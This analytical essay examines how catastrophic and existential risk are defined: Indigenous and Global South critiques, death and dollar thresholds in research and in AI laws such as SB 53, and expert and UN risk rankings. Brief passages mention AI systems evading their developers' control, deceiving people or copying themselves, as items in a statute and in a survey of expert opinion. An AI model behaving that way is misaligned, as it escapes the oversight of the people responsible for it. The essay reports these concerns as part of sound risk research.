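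The *Response* accuses critics, with some justification, of cutting important qualifications from Bostrom's work. Torres quotes Bostrom's description of a recoverable collapse of civilization as "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind", but omits the next sentence, which suggests that perhaps people should regard both collapse and extinction as "unimaginably bad outcomes". Bostrom also wrote that reducing existential risk should be priority "number one, two, three, and four" for standard utilitarians, and Torres left out the reference to utilitarians. Restoring the missing words changes the impression of how Bostrom feels about smaller disasters more than it changes what a utilitarian would fund first with a limited budget.

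### Worlds that have already ended

Bostrom gives genocide as his example of a local but terminal disaster, adding in brackets that "this happened to several Indian nations", and then turns to dangers to humanity as a whole. Some Indigenous writers instead start their discussion of catastrophe with what happened to those nations.

Kyle Whyte, a philosopher of Potawatomi descent, argues in *Climate change: an unprecedentedly old catastrophe* (2019) that Indigenous peoples in North America "have already passed through human-caused ecological catastrophe" at least once. He gives the example of his own ancestors. In the nineteenth century the United States forced some Potawatomi to move about 1,000 miles from the Great Lakes to the Great Plains, where they had to adjust rapidly to a different climate and different plants and animals. For them the change was as sudden as many of the climate disasters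 that other people now fear.

Whyte writes in *Indigenous science (fiction) for the Anthropocene* that stories that treat climate apocalypse only as a future event can erase peoples whose societies colonial violence has already transformed. Some of these peoples see the present as the dystopia. He made the same point on the podcast For The Wild, saying that his ancestors would have found today's landscape as extreme as the settings of many Hollywood films. The scholar Grace Dillon, quoted in Literary Hub's *Writing Toward a Definition of Indigenous Futurism*, likewise refers to "our post-Native Apocalypse world". Sylvia Wynter, a Jamaican theorist whose work critics have applied to AI research, argues more broadly that people often mistake Western man for humanity.

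The argument is that a people's world can end while the species survives. This has happened many times, often because of other people's actions. So a field that claims to study the end of the world but starts with dangers to everyone treats the survival of the societies that destroyed others as the survival of the world.

The last step is hasty. "Existential risk" refers to threats to the species, and someone can study those without denying that the worlds of particular peoples have ended, just as an oncologist can study cancer without denying heart disease. Bostrom plainly doesn't deny it. The disagreement is over which losses deserve their own field and a large share of the money. I expect Whyte and Bostrom would disagree little about extinction itself, since it would end every people's world at once.

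The argument is stronger against the other half of the definition, unrecoverable collapse. Such a collapse destroys a way of life but leaves survivors, and many Indigenous peoples have been through something similar. Whyte (2016), in *Our Ancestors' Dystopia Now*, explains that Indigenous conservationists often try to sustain particular plants and animals that have been part of their societies for generations. People can lose their relationships with these species without dying, so a definition based on a number of deaths would miss the loss. If the end of industrial civilization would be a catastrophe beyond the deaths it caused, then the destruction of an Indigenous society seems to be one too, on a smaller scale.

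A longtermist could answer that industrial civilization might lead to trillions of future lives, but this answer relies on the disputed idea of potential, which here does favour one kind of society. Bostrom's own categories could correct this. He counts a local disaster as terminal if it permanently and radically reduces people's potential to live "the sort of life they aspire to". Those people would decide what they aspire to, and it need not include technological maturity.

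Farwa Sial, then a research fellow at the University of Manchester, makes a related criticism of "polycrisis", a term for crises that make one another worse. In *Whose Polycrisis?* (2023), Sial asks why commentators announced a polycrisis in 2022, after the pandemic and the Russian invasion of Ukraine. The War on Terror had already ravaged entire countries without causing comparable alarm about the world order. For a ten-year-old in Afghanistan, Yemen or Haiti, Sial writes, life has always been a polycrisis. Sial also objects that talk of entangled systems leaves out the people and companies responsible.

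Defenders of the term can reply that it describes how trouble spreads, not how badly people suffer. A war that interrupts grain exports from the Black Sea can raise the price of bread in Egypt, while an equally deadly war in Yemen may have less effect on markets elsewhere. Sial disputes this example, because food prices were rising before the invasion of Ukraine, and blames speculation by banks. The difference in how effects spread is still a fair reason to study the two wars differently, and poor countries that import food have much to gain from such research. But under this definition, a disaster in a well-connected economy will qualify as global sooner than an equally deadly one in a poor and isolated country. This is unfair only if people take "global" to mean that the disaster matters more, as well as that its effects spread.

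People may also disagree about whether a change is a crisis at all. Ang (2025), in *Why the Polycrisis can also be a Polytunity*, argues that the polycrisis paralyses mainly those attached to an older, Western-centred order, and that others, especially in the Global South, can treat it as a chance to rethink development. Sial similarly thinks a wider spread of power could benefit poorer countries. IDS's *Are we in the age of the polycrisis* raises the question of whose crises get priority, and suggests that policymakers in the North might name very different ones. These arguments apply to catastrophic risk research only where it treats the stability of the present order as good in itself, so they don't help in deciding whether to worry about an engineered virus.

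### The field's attempt to correct itself

Some people in the field accept much of this criticism. In the discussion below Belfield's reply, the Cambridge co-director called it a valid concern that the field began in elite British universities and American communities. The co-director wrote that such a group would probably miss important values, and that its plans would lack legitimacy elsewhere.

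Two years later, 18 people signed the *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* (Futerman et al., 2023) after a workshop that the Oxford and Cambridge institutes held in May 2023. The signatories acknowledge that global inequality has kept important voices out of the field, and they call for more opportunities for people outside the United States and Northern Europe and more attention to non-Western ethics. They also report that some signatories see existential risk as inseparable from risks to individuals, communities or specific "worlds". In support, they cite an article by Mitchell and Chaudhury on white visions of the apocalypse, so an argument close to Whyte's had reached people at the centre of the field.

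The statement also asks the field to share out the power to support research, which a few funders hold. According to Cremer and Kemp, by December 2021 Open Philanthropy had given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI, though not all of it concerned existential risk, compared with $99 million for biosecurity and pandemics and $37 million for global catastrophic risks. The signatories could recommend that donors share this power but could not make them do so.

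Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum were sceptical of the *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies*. One asked which neglected subjects deserved another look and which were neglected for good reason. Another suspected that "diversity" meant more left-wing environmentalism, since nobody was asking for more Trump supporters. The first objection is more useful because the statement names neglected disciplines, such as anthropology and peace studies, but sets no targets and commits no money. Mónica Ulloa Ruiz of Riesgos Catastróficos Globales signed the statement and translated it into Spanish, but no signatory listed an institution in Africa or Asia.

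Futerman and colleagues admit that a more varied field would have more conflict and take longer to agree on priorities, but they think the benefits outweigh these drawbacks. A donor giving money this year would still have to choose between reducing a small risk of extinction and helping an atoll nation survive, and people who agree that both are catastrophes may disagree about which should come first.

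## Death and dollar thresholds in definitions and laws

An AI accident that killed 51 people could count as a catastrophe under Californian law. A disaster that killed everybody in the United States and the European Union, about 790 million people, would fall just short of the threshold in a definition that many catastrophic risk researchers use. These texts nearly all come from rich countries, so location can't explain why their numbers differ so much. The choice of unit matters more to people in poor countries, because a death counts the same everywhere, while a dollar threshold is easier to reach where buildings are expensive and companies are large.

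### Where the numbers come from

The field's best-known numbers began as examples. Bostrom and Cirkovic wrote that a disaster with 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage, such as a major earthquake, would not count as a global catastrophe, but one with 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses, such as an influenza pandemic, would count "even if some region of the world escaped unscathed". They left everything in between vague and saw no need for an exact cut-off. Readers soon treated the higher figures as the cut-off. Baum (2009), for instance, reviewed their book and gave the definition as roughly 10 million or more deaths, or $10 trillion or more in losses.

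Later definitions raised the death threshold and dropped the dollar threshold. In 2016 the Global Challenges Foundation suggested a loss of at least 10 per cent of the world's population, which today would be about 820 million people. In 2022 Kemp and a different group of colleagues proposed 25 per cent, together with severe disruption of systems such as food supply. They wanted to distinguish unprecedented disasters from those people have lived through. Sundaram and Mani, who trace this history, call both the 2008 figures and the 10 per cent threshold arbitrary, but they use 10 per cent in their own working definition, with a change in humanity's future trajectory as an alternative criterion.

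The American Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act sets no numerical threshold. Its definitions, in govinfo's *Title 6—Domestic Security* (2022), describe a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". They limit existential risk to human extinction, leaving out the disputed idea of lost potential.

The Act is less global in its definition of "global catastrophic and existential threats". A threat can qualify by significantly harming human civilization or by causing critical infrastructure to fail, and American law defines critical infrastructure as systems vital to the United States. The collapse of the American power grid would therefore qualify as an infrastructure failure, while the collapse of Nigeria's would have to significantly harm human civilization, which is a much harder test to meet. A domestic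 security law can reasonably put its own country first, but a UN body that copied the wording would need to change the infrastructure test.

Texts about AI mostly use lower thresholds. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate AI risks on a scale from negligible to catastrophic. The top level covered more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or harms without a natural unit, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide.

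California's *Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) sets a far lower threshold for developers of the models trained with the most computing power. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

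The definition doesn't limit where the victims live, so 51 deaths in Lagos would count. But it excludes risks from the US federal government's lawful activity, which could include military operations that kill people abroad.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same thresholds and list of incidents as California's SB 53 (New York State Senate, *Section 1420*, 2026). According to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the final version brought some key definitions into line with California's. Legislators in both states halved the casualty figure from earlier versions of their bills but kept the $1 billion figure. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft of SB 53 gives the casualty figure as more than 100 people, and the Kiowa County Press reported the same figure for the bill that New York's legislators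 approved in June 2025.

SB 53 also requires large developers to publish their own thresholds for deciding when a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. OpenAI had already defined severe harm in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic used similar figures in its first Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. An incident that killed 60 people would have been catastrophic under SB 53 but well below either company's figure.

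| Text | People | Money | Money divided by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom and Cirkovic (example that counts) | 10 million deaths | $10 trillion | $1 million |
| Global Challenges Foundation, 2016 | 10% of world population | None | None |
| Kemp and colleagues, 2022 | 25% of world population, plus disruption of critical systems | None | None |
| US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, 2022 | No number | No number | None |
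| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 version | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Around $100 million |
| Saeri and colleagues | More than 1 million deaths | More than $100 billion | $100,000 |
| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion | $20 million |
| RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion | $20 million |

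The 10 per cent definition requires about 16 million times as many deaths as SB 53. The texts' different purposes help explain the gap. Researchers use a definition to choose a subject. A legislature uses one to decide when a company has to write reports and take precautions, and it would be foolish to wait for 820 million deaths before requiring them.

### Dollars per death

The "or" in each text means that either loss is enough, not that the two are equally bad, so the last column of the table is not the price of a life. A school can suspend pupils for hitting a teacher or for missing 30 days of classes without treating the two as equally serious. Bostrom and Cirkovic probably just chose round numbers. Their example of a disaster that is too small, with 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in losses, also gives $1 million per death.

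The scale that Saeri and colleagues used is an example of how inconsistent paired death and dollar thresholds can be. "Substantial" harm ends at 99 casualties or $100 million, which is about $1 million per casualty. "Severe" harm ends at 1 million deaths or $10 billion, which is $10,000 per death, and the ratio rises to $100,000 at the start of "catastrophic". Nobody can have intended the value of a life to vary in this way. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions at each level may not be equivalent, and that experts may have focused on money if it was easier to quantify.

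If a disaster causes more damage per death than the ratio of the dollar threshold to the death threshold, it will reach the dollar threshold first. Otherwise, it will reach the death threshold first.

Hurricane Katrina in 2005 caused about $125 billion in damage and killed about 1,800 people in the United States, or roughly $70 million in damage per death. The 2010 earthquake in Haiti caused about $8 billion in damage and killed at least 100,000 people, or at most $80,000 per death. If larger and smaller disasters of each type kept the same ratio of damage to deaths, the two types would first pass either the death or the dollar threshold at very different death tolls.

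| Thresholds | Disaster like Katrina | Disaster like the Haiti earthquake |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million deaths or $10 trillion | About 143,000 deaths | 10 million deaths |
| 1 million deaths or $100 billion | About 1,400 deaths | 1 million deaths |
| More than 50 casualties or $1 billion | About 14 deaths | 51 deaths |

Under the AI survey's thresholds, the disaster in the poorer country has to kill about 700 times as many people to qualify, compared with three to four times as many under California's. The gap narrows as the ratio of dollars to deaths rises, because disasters then more often reach the death threshold before the dollar threshold. By halving the casualty figure, legislators also halved this gap, presumably unintentionally.

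A serious AI failure could be a cyberattack that destroys a great deal of wealth and kills nobody, in which case only the dollar threshold would matter. On rounded World Bank figures for 2024, $100 billion was about 0.3 per cent of annual US gross domestic product (GDP). It was nearly twice the GDP of Uganda, almost six times that of Madagascar and nine times that of Malawi, so an attack that stopped all economic activity in Malawi for a year would fall far short of the threshold. If falls in share prices count as financial loss, an event that most people didn't notice would have passed the threshold in January 2025, when Nvidia's shareholders lost almost $600 billion in a single day.

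The comparison with GDP somewhat overstates the problem. A country's buildings, roads and land are usually worth several times what it produces in a year, so a disaster can destroy more than a year's GDP. The complete collapse of Malawi's economy would also kill many people, and 1 million deaths would be about 5 per cent of its population. A smaller disaster could still ruin the country without reaching either threshold.

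Setting the threshold as a share of national GDP would remove the advantage of rich countries, but very small losses would then qualify in small economies. Ten per cent of the GDP of Tuvalu, a Pacific state of about 10,000 people, is around $6 million. Fixed dollar thresholds also become easier to reach as prices rise and economies grow. The $10 trillion in the 2008 example was about 16 per cent of world output that year and about 9 per cent in 2024.

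### Which disasters would have qualified

The death thresholds are easier to judge when applied to disasters that most people would call catastrophic.

| Disaster | Deaths | More than 1 million | 10 million | 10% of the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza of 1918 | Up to 100 million | Yes | Yes | No |
| HIV/AIDS | About 44 million so far | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bengal famine of 1943 | 2 to 3 million | Yes | No | No |
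| Loss of Tuvalu | From none to about 10,000 | No | No | No |

Sundaram and Mani point out that even the highest estimate for the 1918 influenza, 100 million deaths, was only 5.4 per cent of the world's population. They think the Black Death is one of the few events that reached the usual thresholds. The 10 per cent definition therefore excludes nearly all catastrophes in recorded history, European ones as much as Asian ones, including both world wars.

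The 2008 standard counts far more events as global catastrophes, including several of the worst disasters of colonial rule. Bostrom and Cirkovic listed the Taiping Rebellion, the famine of China's Great Leap Forward, the famines in British India, and the deaths of Native Americans from smallpox and other diseases that followed European colonizers. They added that the Belgian Congo perhaps belonged on the list too. These examples are evidence against the view that the field ignores suffering outside the West.

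How events are grouped can matter as much as the death threshold. The Bengal famine alone killed far fewer than 10 million people, but Bostrom and Cirkovic counted India's famines together. They acknowledged that the length of their list depended on how one separates and classifies misfortunes. HIV/AIDS qualifies only if one adds up deaths over several years, since it never killed many more than 2 million people in a year. Counted this way, malaria, which kills about 600,000 people a year, passes 10 million about every 17 years. Few people call malaria a global catastrophe, though it is hard to see why a slow disaster should matter less than a fast one that kills as many people.

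The Bengal famine killed up to 5 per cent of Bengal's roughly 60 million people, about the same share as the 1918 influenza killed worldwide on the highest estimate. Someone living in Bengal in 1943 therefore faced a comparable danger, even though the influenza, on that estimate, killed more than 30 times as many people in total.

COVID-19 is a borderline case under the threshold of 10 million deaths. Sundaram and Mani give a global figure of 7 million deaths and an upper estimate of 20 million, so whether the pandemic passed the threshold depends on how many deaths went unrecorded. Many of those were in countries that register deaths poorly, and a death threshold is fair to poor countries only if their deaths are counted. The pandemic passed the dollar threshold more easily. In 2022 the International Monetary Fund expected the cumulative loss of output to reach $13.8 trillion, most of which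 would naturally come from the largest economies.

The loss of Tuvalu would not meet any of these thresholds. Its whole population is about the size of the death toll that Bostrom and Cirkovic give as an example of a disaster too small to count. Rising seas would probably not kill most Tuvaluans, because they would leave first. The country could lose its land, and perhaps its government, with almost no deaths, so lowering the death threshold would not make the loss count.

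### Threats to a nation or a community

Catastrophe can also be defined by what has stopped existing. Huggel, Bouwer and colleagues (2022), in *The existential risk space of climate change*, call a risk existential if it threatens the existence of a person, a community, a nation state or humanity. They normally count threats to physical survival and to basic needs, such as food, water and shelter, as existential. They count threats to well-being only in exceptional cases, for example if a country can no longer offer its people an acceptable life and so cannot survive as a country.

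Under this definition, the loss of Tuvalu is existential for Tuvalu no matter how few people die. The definition can also cover the end of a way of life. Huggel and colleagues mention Indigenous people in the Andes who say their community would no longer exist if the glaciers disappeared.

The definition also gives a "wet-bulb" temperature of 35°C as an example of a fixed physical limit. At that combination of heat and humidity, people cannot survive for long even in ideal conditions. But Huggel and colleagues note that people died in the 2003 European heatwave at wet-bulb temperatures below 28°C. Whether heat kills someone also depends on their age, health and surroundings, so even a limit set by the human body doesn't mark the same danger for everyone.

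The authors worked in Switzerland, Germany, Finland, Austria and the United States. So researchers in rich countries can write a definition that includes small and poor nations, which is evidence against the idea that researchers' location determines which definition they choose. But Huggel and colleagues say that leaders of small island states had used the language of survival for much longer, so the idea may have come from people who faced the danger.

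This is one of the uses of "existential risk" that Jehn and colleagues tried to screen out of their survey, and they cite the article by Huggel and colleagues as an example. Huggel and colleagues describe the risk field too narrowly when they say that it would not count the 1918 influenza. The 10 per cent definition does exclude it, but Bostrom and Cirkovic include it in their list.

A drawback of the broad definition is that it also counts a risk to one person's life as existential. Huggel and colleagues accept that COVID-19 could be an existential risk for an elderly patient but threaten only the well-being of a healthy one. They suggest that a threat to a nation could count as a high level of existential risk and a threat to an individual as a low one, but they don't develop the ranking, so it would be little help to a donor choosing between causes.

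Still, anyone using the definition has to say whose existence they mean. *Existential Change* recommends much the same for research on climate risk. Researchers would use "existential risk" in its ordinary sense, a risk to the existence of something, and specify whether that something is humanity as a whole or something smaller. They could still call a risk to all of humanity an "extinction risk." The risk field would lose very little apart from its exclusive use of a powerful word.

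### The dispute over the value of a life in 1995

Governments from the Global South have objected to a measure of catastrophe before, with some success. In 1995 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, was preparing a report on the economics of global warming, and one chapter put a money value on the deaths that warming would cause. The journalist Fred Pearce reported in *Global row over value of human life* (1995) that the values ranged from $1.5 million for people in the richest countries to $100,000 for people in poorer ones. At those values, 150,000 deaths in a poor country count the same as 10,000 in a rich one.

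The economists based these amounts on what people would pay to avoid a risk of death. A later IPCC report explains the method in *The Use of Average Damages*. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $10 to reduce their risk of dying by one in 100,000. Together they would pay $1 million to save one life on average, so the "value of a statistical life" is $1 million. If people in a poorer town could afford only 67 cents each, the value there would be $67,000, even if they feared death just as much.

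The Independent reported that the documents called the calculations controversial and said they "reflect discrimination against the less well off". At a meeting in Geneva that July, the governments of India, China, Cuba, Brazil and Peru said the work contained errors, according to Down To Earth's *Choppy weather at climate meet*. A letter later reproduced by the Global Commons Institute, a British campaign group, appears to put India's case. Its author refused to accept anything that was "not ethically justifiable, technically accurate" or in the interests of poor people. Government delegates rejected the draft summary and asked for one value for everybody, preferably the higher one.

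The economists had a serious defence. David Pearce of University College London, who co-wrote the chapter, replied that critics had not understood the method, Times Higher Education reported. The chapter described what studies in different countries had found people willing to pay, which reflects their budgets rather than their worth. Such numbers can help a poor country decide how to spend its own money. If Malawi's government valued safety at American prices, it might build expensive crash barriers while people needed food.

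This defence is much weaker when one country causes the damage and another suffers it. People in Bangladesh faced a danger that came mainly from other countries' emissions; they were not deciding how much of their own income to spend on safety. The method treated harm to them as less costly because they were poor. According to Times Higher Education, the revised summary acknowledged that valuing every life equally would have reversed the chapter's conclusion.

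The economists included R. K. Pachauri of the Tata Energy Research Institute in India, so India's government was objecting partly to an Indian researcher's work, and the dispute wasn't strictly geographic either. Pachauri and the British authors worked in the same discipline, and its standard method produced the unequal values.

Today's thresholds are fairer than the 1995 chapter in one important respect, because none of them gives less weight to a death in a poor country. But like the chapter, the thresholds that add up money losses give more weight to what happens to richer people, whether or not anyone puts a price on their lives. One way to avoid this is to apply the average value of a harm in every country, as the IPCC's later report described. A designer of an AI survey could do something similar by counting the people who lose most of their income instead of the dollars lost.

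The governments that objected in 1995 could also block the summary, because the IPCC needs its members' approval. People in Malawi have no comparable say over a survey's rating scale or a law in California.

### The case for high thresholds

Defenders of high thresholds can accept that smaller disasters are terrible and still want a field that excludes them. Health ministries, aid agencies, insurers and the UN already work on epidemics, droughts and floods, while very few people plan for the loss of a tenth of humanity. A definition that also covered ordinary disasters would probably draw attention back to those disasters, since they happen every year and have established constituencies. The American Act, as published by govinfo, reflects this concern by requiring the government's report to list potential catastrophic or existential threats, "including even those that may have very low likelihood".

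A global disaster also differs from a local one because outside help may be unavailable. When drought ruins the harvest in Malawi, the World Food Programme can buy grain elsewhere. If smoke or ash dimmed the sun over most of the world, harvests would fail in many exporting countries at once and there might be no grain to buy. Plans that assume outside help would be useless, and Malawi could need different plans even more than the United States would. A high threshold can therefore serve people in poor countries by directing attention to disasters in which foreign aid stops.

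But the argument holds only if other institutions handle everything below the threshold. Sundaram and Mani write that many subjects lack even "small-scale" governance. For example, nobody has clear responsibility for relocating an entire country, although small island states are trying to change this. The argument therefore doesn't justify excluding disasters that no other institution handles.

A high threshold is a reasonable way to decide which outcomes a field should try to prevent, but it doesn't justify ignoring smaller events that could lead to them. Sundaram and Mani describe research on volcanic "pinch points", places where a moderate eruption could hit major shipping lanes or submarine cables and spread disruption around the world. Researchers who studied only super-eruptions would miss this danger. Similarly, a fault in a widely used AI system could begin with a small loss in one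 country.

Researchers who want to concentrate on unprecedented disasters do not need a dollar threshold. They can define these disasters by the share of humanity that would die, as the 10 and 25 per cent definitions do. Legislators have a better reason to include money, because a cyberattack could do enormous damage without killing anyone. They could reduce the advantage a dollar threshold gives rich countries by adding a second test, such as the number of people who lose their homes or their access to food and water.

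## Risk rankings by specialists and by surveys in many countries

In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next hundred years at one in ten. The *Global Risk Report* (United Nations, 2024) surveyed officials, campaigners, companies and academics in 136 countries, who ranked AI 17th out of 28 global risks and climate inaction first. Almost half of them lived in Europe or Northern America, and respondents from those regions, as a group, also left AI out of their top ten, so region alone does not seem to explain the difference from Ord's view.

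Rankings like these can help show whether location influences priorities, if people in different places answered the same question. Few surveys of specialists include enough people from poorer countries to allow the comparison. The broader surveys do, but they cover much milder disasters than the ones risk researchers study.

### Ord's estimates and the Persuasion Tournament

Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* were one person's judgements. He put the total risk from all dangers, including some that nobody has thought of yet, at about one in six.

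| Source of existential catastrophe | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| AI that does not share human values | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Very large volcanic eruptions | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Ord warned that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. Even if he had overestimated the risk from AI threefold and underestimated the risk from nuclear war threefold, AI would still be about 11 times as likely to cause an existential catastrophe. The estimates cover only existential catastrophes, so the third row does not count a nuclear war that kills a billion people if the survivors eventually rebuild. In a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord said that climate change now looked less dangerous than when he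 wrote the book and nuclear war looked more dangerous, but he did not replace the table.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, collected estimates from a larger group in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The participants were 80 specialists and 89 "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting world events. They spent months making forecasts and trying to persuade one another. The table gives the median estimates for AI and nuclear weapons.

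| Outcome by 2100 | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills at least 10% of humanity | 12% | 2% |
| Nuclear weapons kill at least 10% of humanity | 8% | 4% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.4% |
| Nuclear weapons cause human extinction | 0.6% | 0.07% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity, but that AI was more likely to cause extinction. So their top priority would depend on whether the goal was to prevent any disaster of that size or only extinction.

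Months of argument hardly narrowed the gap between the specialists and the superforecasters. Saeri and colleagues, who cite the specialists' 3 per cent, note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. Specialists may know more, or people who worry about a danger may be more likely to specialise in it. About 42 per cent of the tournament's specialists had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. The gap therefore seems to reflect profession and social circle more than nationality.

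Some of the shorter-term forecasts can now be checked. On average, the superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025 and have gone much further since. Anyone who thought AI was safe mainly because progress would be slow can no longer rely on that reason, though a bad forecast about mathematics doesn't prove that the extinction estimates were too low.

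### What 272 AI specialists expect

Saeri and colleagues' study is more recent and more detailed, but it covers only AI. It is a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer in several rounds and may revise their answers after seeing their peers' anonymous responses. The 272 experts came from universities, companies, governments and campaign groups. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

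Each expert rated only the risks they knew well from a list of 24. For each one, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Suppose an expert gave 50 points to "substantial" harm (3), 30 to "severe" (4) and 20 to "catastrophic". They would be estimating a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe within five years and an average severity of 0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 5 = 3.7. The experts rated each risk twice, first assuming that governments and companies would carry on as before, and then that they would take practical, cost-effective precautions.

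Without new precautions, the five risks with the highest average severity were:

- dangerous capabilities, such as an AI system's ability to deceive people, design weapons or copy itself;
- competitive dynamics, meaning a race that leads developers or governments to release unsafe systems;
- people using AI for weapons and cyberattacks;
- the concentration of power in the hands of those who control AI;
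- false or misleading information.

The top five averages ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49, so their order means very little. The estimated chances of catastrophe differ more, especially once precautions are included.

| AI risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 without new precautions | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
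| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment (AI acting against human goals) | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |
| Environmental harm | More than 10% | 12% |
| Inequality and unemployment | More than 10% | 11% |

Inequality and unemployment was one of five risks that stayed above 10 per cent even with precautions. Misalignment, the category closest to loss of control, was not among the five. The panel came mostly from North America and Europe and took both dangers seriously, which doesn't fit well with the contrast critics sometimes draw between a Northern fear of runaway machines and a Southern concern about jobs and inequality.

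The comparison between 11 and 9 per cent shouldn't carry much weight, though, because different people rated different risks. At most 66 experts rated inequality and unemployment and at most 34 rated environmental harm, while 125 rated misalignment. An expert on AI and employment may rate the danger from unemployment higher than an expert on misalignment would. The dangerous capabilities category also covers some of the fear of losing control, since it includes harm from misaligned systems. A loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic, so mass unemployment could qualify without killing anybody.

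All the experts, whatever their speciality, also chose the three risks that concerned them most. Only 26.8 per cent chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common concern, followed by 23.5 per cent for power centralization and 22.1 per cent for large-scale disinformation and surveillance. Overreliance on AI was the eighth most common concern but only the 20th most severe risk, so the two methods produced different rankings even within one panel.

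The experts came from 37 countries, which sounds more international than it was. Saeri and colleagues report a region for 211 of them:

| Region | Experts |
|---|---|
| North America | 91 |
| Europe | 76 |
| Asia | 17 |
| Oceania | 15 |
| Middle East | 6 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 3 |
| Africa | 2 |
| Other | 1 |

The panel's two African experts could barely change its average. If both put the chance of some catastrophe at 50 per cent and the other 209 experts put it at 10 per cent, the average would be 10.4 per cent. The panel is therefore useful evidence of what AI specialists in rich countries think, but almost no evidence of whether specialists in Lagos or Nairobi would agree with them. The recruitment method probably contributed to the imbalance. Saeri and colleagues invited people from a database of conference attendees, authors and professional contacts, asked participants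 to nominate colleagues, and let others volunteer.

The experts also rated how vulnerable seven kinds of actor and 14 industries were to each risk. The question didn't distinguish between countries, so the ratings could not show whether the experts were concerned about poorer ones. They rated AI users and members of the public affected by AI as most vulnerable, and held governments and the developers of general-purpose AI most responsible for preventing harm. The industries came from a North American classification, and the study combined agriculture, mining, construction and manufacturing into one category. Most people in Malawi farm, so that category would contain most workers there.

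### The UN's seven regional lists

Unlike the Delphi study, the UN survey allows risk rankings to be compared by location. The UN collected answers online between February and May 2024 and kept 1,111 of the 1,786 responses. It approached governments, campaign groups accredited to the UN, companies in its Global Compact, risk experts and UN staff. A Kenyan who works for an accredited campaign group may have more in common with a Swiss campaigner than with a Kenyan farmer, so the survey is a poor guide to public opinion in Kenya. But because it compares people in fairly similar jobs, it is a better test of whether location affects how people rank risks.

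Respondents rated each of the 28 risks from 1 to 7 on how likely it was to harm a large portion of humanity by 2050, and on how severe the harm would be. The UN combined the two ratings into an importance score. The size of the scores suggests that it multiplied them. For example, climate inaction scored 37.2, and a likelihood of 6 multiplied by a severity of 6.2 would give that score.

The UN then listed the ten most important risks in each of seven regions.

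| Risk | Regions with it in their top ten |
|---|---|
| Climate inaction, large-scale pollution and natural hazards | All seven |
| Misinformation and disinformation | All except Northern Africa and Western Asia |
| Geopolitical tensions | All except Latin America and the Caribbean |
| Rising inequality | All except Eastern and South-Eastern Asia, and Northern Africa and Western Asia |
| Large-scale war | Europe and Northern America; Northern Africa and Western Asia; Sub-Saharan Africa |
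| New pandemic | Eastern and South-Eastern Asia; Sub-Saharan Africa |
| Global financial crisis | Latin America and the Caribbean; Sub-Saharan Africa |
| AI and other frontier technologies | Eastern and South-Eastern Asia; Northern Africa and Western Asia |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Northern Africa and Western Asia |

The lists have a lot in common. Europe and Northern America shares seven of its ten risks with Sub-Saharan Africa, eight with Central and Southern Asia and nine with Oceania. Its smallest overlap is six, with Northern Africa and Western Asia. Two lists of ten drawn at random from the 28 risks would share between three and four on average.

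Some differences are the opposite of what the criticism predicts. AI appears in two lists from outside Europe and Northern America, the region where most people who study catastrophic AI risk live. Respondents in Sub-Saharan Africa ranked new pandemics, another of the risk field's main subjects, higher than respondents anywhere else. Their list also includes a global financial crisis and armed or criminal groups, which the field rarely studies. Europe and Northern America's list has biodiversity decline, shortages of natural resources and mass movements of people instead.

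People also don't always rank the nearest danger first. India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons and have fought several wars, yet neither war nor weapons of mass destruction made the top ten in Central and Southern Asia. But the list is based on only 79 respondents across the region, so it may not represent Indian or Pakistani opinion.

The two regional lists that include AI also come from small groups of 90 people in Eastern and South-Eastern Asia and 71 in Northern Africa and Western Asia. Small differences in their ratings could easily have moved AI in or out of the top ten. In the worldwide ranking, AI came 17th with a score of 31.0, and large-scale war came tenth with 32.6. If each risk's likelihood and severity ratings were equal, a difference of about 0.14 points in both ratings, on a seven-point scale, would account for that seven-place gap.

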